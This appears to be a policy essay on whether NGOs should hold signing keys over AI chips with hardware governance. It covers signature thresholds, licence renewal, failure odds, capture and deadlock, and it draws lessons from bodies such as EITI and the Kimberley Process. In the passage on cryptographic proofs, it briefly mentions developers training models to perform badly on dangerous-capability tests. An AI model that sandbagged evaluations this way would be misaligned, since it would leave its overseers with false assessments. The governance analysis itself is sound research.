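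Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, comes a little closer to an NGO key. In *d/acc* (2025), he suggests that industrial AI chips should need three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. An NGO might qualify, but he does not mention NGOs. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for public participation in governing AI agents, locates authority in the key that signs a chip's licence. Possible holders include a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent (a third party that keeps the key for others). The proposal covers agents already in use, not the training of new models.

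Tech Policy Press' *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy* proposes boards that would include civil society and have legal authority to reject AI applications that violate fundamental rights. Because board members would hold no key to the compute, they would rely on a government or court to enforce a rejection.

There may also be no keys to share. Aarne and Petrie compare two types of agreement between states. In one, the chips enforce common rules. In the other, the chips only produce evidence of whether each state is keeping its promises, and the other states retaliate if it is not. They think the second type would probably be more stable, but it would give an NGO nothing to approve or refuse.

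### Three powers a key might carry

A key could cover individual uses of chips, such as one large training run. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start such a job only after every party had signed it. They compare this to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open. If a required holder refuses or a seat is empty, the run does not start, but other work continues, including runs that already have approval. A blocked run therefore hurts one developer, and a biased keyholder could use this power to favour another. This power also requires the most work from the holder, who has to judge each run.

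If the key covers changes to the rules, a refusal or an empty seat leaves the old rules in force on every chip. This helps an NGO that wants strict rules only if the old ones are already strict. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which the first rules are very restrictive and later ones can only loosen them. An NGO with a veto would be in a strong position under a ratchet, much as environmental groups were at FSC once protecting intact forests had become the default.

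Expiry dates can turn the power to refuse new rules into the power to shut down all the chips, which lock if the key holders cannot agree on an update before the current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie would prevent this by letting a smaller number of holders, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. An NGO could then veto a change without shutting down the industry. Another option is for chips to fall back on permanent basic rules that allow small computations but not frontier research, though Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult in early versions.

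The same updates would include security patches. If the drafters put a patch and a looser rule into one file, an NGO could not refuse the rule without leaving the flaw open. The key holders would need a way to sign patches separately.

A key could also stop work already under way. Chips could need licences that are renewed regularly, so that a refusal or an empty seat stops them when the current licence runs out. In the scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Alternatively, stopping the chips could require a signed order, in which case a holder who refuses to sign or is missing makes it harder to stop them. An NGO that wanted to be able to halt dangerous work would be better off with renewals, while a developer worried about accidental shutdowns would prefer stop orders.

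Buterin's weekly signatures would renew permission for all the chips at once, with no way to approve one device and not the others. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Nobody could use the signatures to punish a single company, but the keyholders could not stop one reckless developer without stopping everyone. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the damage by applying the veto only to research chips and leaving chips that run existing AI services under simpler rules.

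Refusing a renewal is also a slow way to stop a run. If licences last three months, an NGO that learns of a danger halfway through has to wait about six weeks for its refusal to take effect. Weekly licences would shorten the wait to a few days but require 52 rounds of signatures a year. Stopping a run within hours would require a stop order.

### Nine keys under three rules

Suppose there are nine keys, three each for governments, companies and civil society. All the holders want to approve a decision, but each has a 5% chance of being unable to sign, perhaps because of illness, a cyberattack or a lost device. Assume that these failures are independent.

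If any six of the nine signatures are enough, the decision fails only when four or more holders are unavailable. The chance that exactly *k* are unavailable is the number of ways to choose *k* holders from nine, times 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ. This is 63.025% for none, 29.854% for one, 6.285% for two and 0.772% for three. These add up to 99.936%, so the decision fails about 0.06% of the time.

If a decision needs at least two signatures from each group, it needs at least six in total. A group can supply two signatures if all three of its holders are available (0.95³ = 0.857375) or exactly two are (3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.135375), so each group has a 0.99275 chance of doing so. The chance that all three groups succeed is 0.99275³, or 97.8%, and the decision fails about 2.2% of the time.

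If all nine must sign, the chance of success is 0.95⁹, or 63%, and the decision fails about 37% of the time.

| Rule | Civil-society refusals that block | Chance of failure when everyone wants to sign | The same with one civil-society key vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine | Even three are not enough | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Six of nine, with two from each group | 2 | 2.2% | 11% |
| All nine | 1 | 37% | 100% |

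Under the first rule, the six government and company holders can approve anything without civil society if all of them sign. If the three civil-society holders refuse, a single absence among the six blocks the decision, and at least one of the six is absent about a quarter of the time. The six can try again later, so civil society can delay a decision but not veto it.

The second rule lets civil society block decisions, but it lets companies and governments do the same. If two company holders refuse to sign a stricter rule, the looser one stays in force. Company members of EITI's board had the same power when civil society wanted to remove an alternate who represented Exxon.

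The failure rates matter more when the holders have to sign often. With weekly renewals, the first rule would fail about once in 30 years, the second about once a year and the third about 19 times a year. A longer signing period would prevent most failures caused by absence, though not those caused by refusal. If holders could sign on any of four days, with an independent 5% chance of being unavailable on each, a holder would miss all four once in 160,000 renewals. Even the rule requiring all nine holders to sign would then fail only about 0.006% of the time.

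The weakest assumption is that holders become unavailable independently of one another, since NGOs may share a funder, a software supplier or a hosting organisation. If one fault made all three civil-society holders unavailable together 5% of the time, the second rule would fail 6.4% of the time instead of 2.2%. The holders would need separate equipment and offices, preferably in different countries.

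### Design lessons from the eight bodies

None of the eight bodies had to decide within hours, and none physically controlled a machine, so even the best-supported lessons come from slower and more forgiving settings.

The evidence for group thresholds is strong. Civil society can block decisions without allies at EITI and ICoCA because its votes count separately, whereas at the Global Fund its three seats share a group with seven developing countries. The threshold also needs protection. EITI's articles may let countries and companies remove it without any civil-society votes. Chips could have the same weakness. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, so six governments and companies might approve a "routine" update that deleted the civil-society keys. Any update that could alter the list of keys, or the code that counts signatures, should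 therefore need two civil-society signatures.

The record strongly supports self-selection as a safeguard. Governments questioned the choice of NGO delegates at UNAIDS, and a rival nomination caused the walkout at EITI's meeting in Lima. The evidence that self-selected representatives make better decisions is weak. Compute keys add a technical problem, because replacing a keyholder means changing the public keys stored in every chip, which other groups would have to approve. With existing cryptography, the chips could instead store one public key for civil society as a whole. Its members would hold three shares of the private key, and signing would take two of them. They could then replace a member by issuing new shares, without other groups' approval.

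The record contains strong warnings about secrecy but little evidence on how to overcome it. EFF left the Global Network Initiative because companies could not talk about secret orders, and ICoCA's staff cannot see how auditors reach their conclusions. Sastry and colleagues expect the same problem with joint control of training, since keyholders need to understand a run whose details may be commercially sensitive. They suggest limiting what keyholders receive and using cryptographic proofs that confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it.

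FlexHEGs could provide some of these proofs. A guarantee processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a compute limit, or that a model took a certain safety test, without revealing the model. But these proofs cover only what a chip can measure. Petrie and colleagues admit that developers might train models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Aarne and Petrie point out that whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the results. An NGO asked to approve a run would still need to question the people in charge of it.

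Delegations from poorer countries struggled to attend meetings and get through the papers, which is strong evidence that a lack of money limits participation. The evidence on whether funding keeps recipients from speaking out is weak. An NGO holding a key would need engineers, security staff and someone able to sign at night, which few NGOs could afford on their own. Funding it through a levy on AI chips, paid years in advance, would be safer than relying on grants from the companies whose runs it had to approve.

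There is strong evidence that bodies need a rule for empty seats. ICoCA's board could not take decisions in April 2026 because too few company directors attended. The Global Fund, by contrast, counts silence as consent when it decides by email. Neither rule suits a key over frontier AI. An attendance requirement would let a cyberattack on two NGOs stop the chips, and counting silence as consent would let the same attack remove civil society's veto.

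A chip also cannot distinguish a holder who refuses from one who is missing, because it receives no signature either way. Keyholders could solve this by signing their refusals. A missing holder's alternate could then step in, and if neither responded for some weeks, the remaining holders could extend the old rules but not adopt new ones. Civil society would have to decide in advance whether its holders could walk out. The Kimberley plenaries carried on without the NGO coalition, but if chips needed regular renewals, two holders could shut them down by walking out.

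The last lesson, for which the evidence is strong, is that control over enforcement matters. NGOs won votes on certification at FSC, but private auditors still applied the rules. A chip that enforces its own rules would remove this weakness when the chip is used, but not when it is made. An NGO would still have to know that the code it signed did what the drafters claimed and that the processors were genuine. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on about one device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. They would also station staff from each major group of states in the factories. A civil-society inspector could join them, as NGO members join review visits in the Kimberley Process.

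Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that people meant to stop AI systems need information, authority, independence and time. A key would supply only the authority. They also regard a power to stop as unproven until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. For a compute key, this would mean regular drills in which the holders actually let the licences on some chips expire.

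### Objections to an NGO key

NGOs are unelected, so it is reasonable to ask why they should have a veto over technology that affects everyone. Sastry and colleagues warn that joint control could give each party with a veto great power, and that vetoes meant to protect people have blocked desirable progress in other fields. The executives who currently approve training runs are also unelected, but that alone does not justify giving the same power to another unelected group.

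An NGO with a veto cannot start a run, write a rule or direct a company. Under the two-per-group rule, it also needs a second NGO to agree with it. A veto might even help some developers, because a halt that covered every chip would hold back their rivals too. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest AI companies declared in September 2026 that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

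The objection is harder to answer on the question of whom the NGOs represent. The Global Fund's Communities delegation speaks for people living with three particular diseases, but frontier AI affects no similarly clear group. An NGO therefore has a weak claim to block a single training run on everyone's behalf, and a stronger one to guard rules that governments have already adopted, because a refusal then preserves a public decision. If even this seemed excessive, civil society could instead have the power to delay a decision for 30 days and publish its reasons.

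Deadlock is also a serious risk. Aarne and Petrie expect that adding keyholders would slow down changes while AI develops quickly. If every keyholder must agree to a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high tolerance for risk. Adding cautious NGOs would not solve this, because they could block looser rules but could not force the others to accept tighter ones. Such a deadlock can last for decades. The Kimberley Process has barely changed its definition of a conflict diamond since 2003.

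Letting a majority extend the existing rules would keep the chips running during a deadlock, but it would not produce better rules. So the first set of rules would have to be strict enough to be acceptable even if nobody ever agreed on another. Governments might accept such rules after a serious accident, but Aarne and Petrie think governments are unlikely to adopt anything like flexHEGs unless they believe AI is about as dangerous as nuclear technology.

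Someone might also capture the keyholders. A company could fund them, a government could order an NGO on its territory to sign, and a hacker could steal a key. Azerbaijan's use of friendly NGOs to lobby EITI shows that governments will work to influence a governance body this way. A key would be worth more than a vote at EITI, so people would try harder to control one. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state that has secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could withhold its signature to keep its rivals under the old rules. If such a state controlled two NGOs, it could have them withhold theirs instead and not reveal itself.

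Requiring two of three signatures gives some protection against capture. If each NGO independently had a 10% chance of being captured, the chance of losing at least two would be 2.8%. That chance would be higher if the NGOs were under the same pressure, so they should be based in different countries and have different funders. Buterin suggests requiring proof that the signatures are on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. This would expose secret approvals but not a holder's reasons for refusing to sign.

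The most damaging objection is that developers could use chips outside the scheme. When the first flexHEG chips arrived, almost all of the world's computing power would still come from ordinary chips, and factories could keep making chips without the extra hardware. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that large-scale smuggling is already undermining US export controls. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Buterin thinks that whatever is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years.

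Aarne and Petrie would answer this with a register of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres, backed by intelligence agencies looking for violations. They accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but doubt that this would be enough to build the most powerful models. Scher and colleagues would go further and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats flexHEGs as one layer of protection among several, which seems right. FlexHEGs could delay dangerous work on the largest models even if they could not prevent it indefinitely.

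All these measures depend on governments, because an NGO could not register the world's chips or search a secret data centre. If governments exempted their own militaries, as Buterin expects them to do with most safety rules, the NGO's refusal would not apply to some of the most dangerous projects. If they made the hardware voluntary, companies could respond to a refusal by working outside the scheme, as loggers can when FSC rules are strict. Civil society would therefore need to insist on mandatory hardware and a narrow military exemption before agreeing to hold a key.
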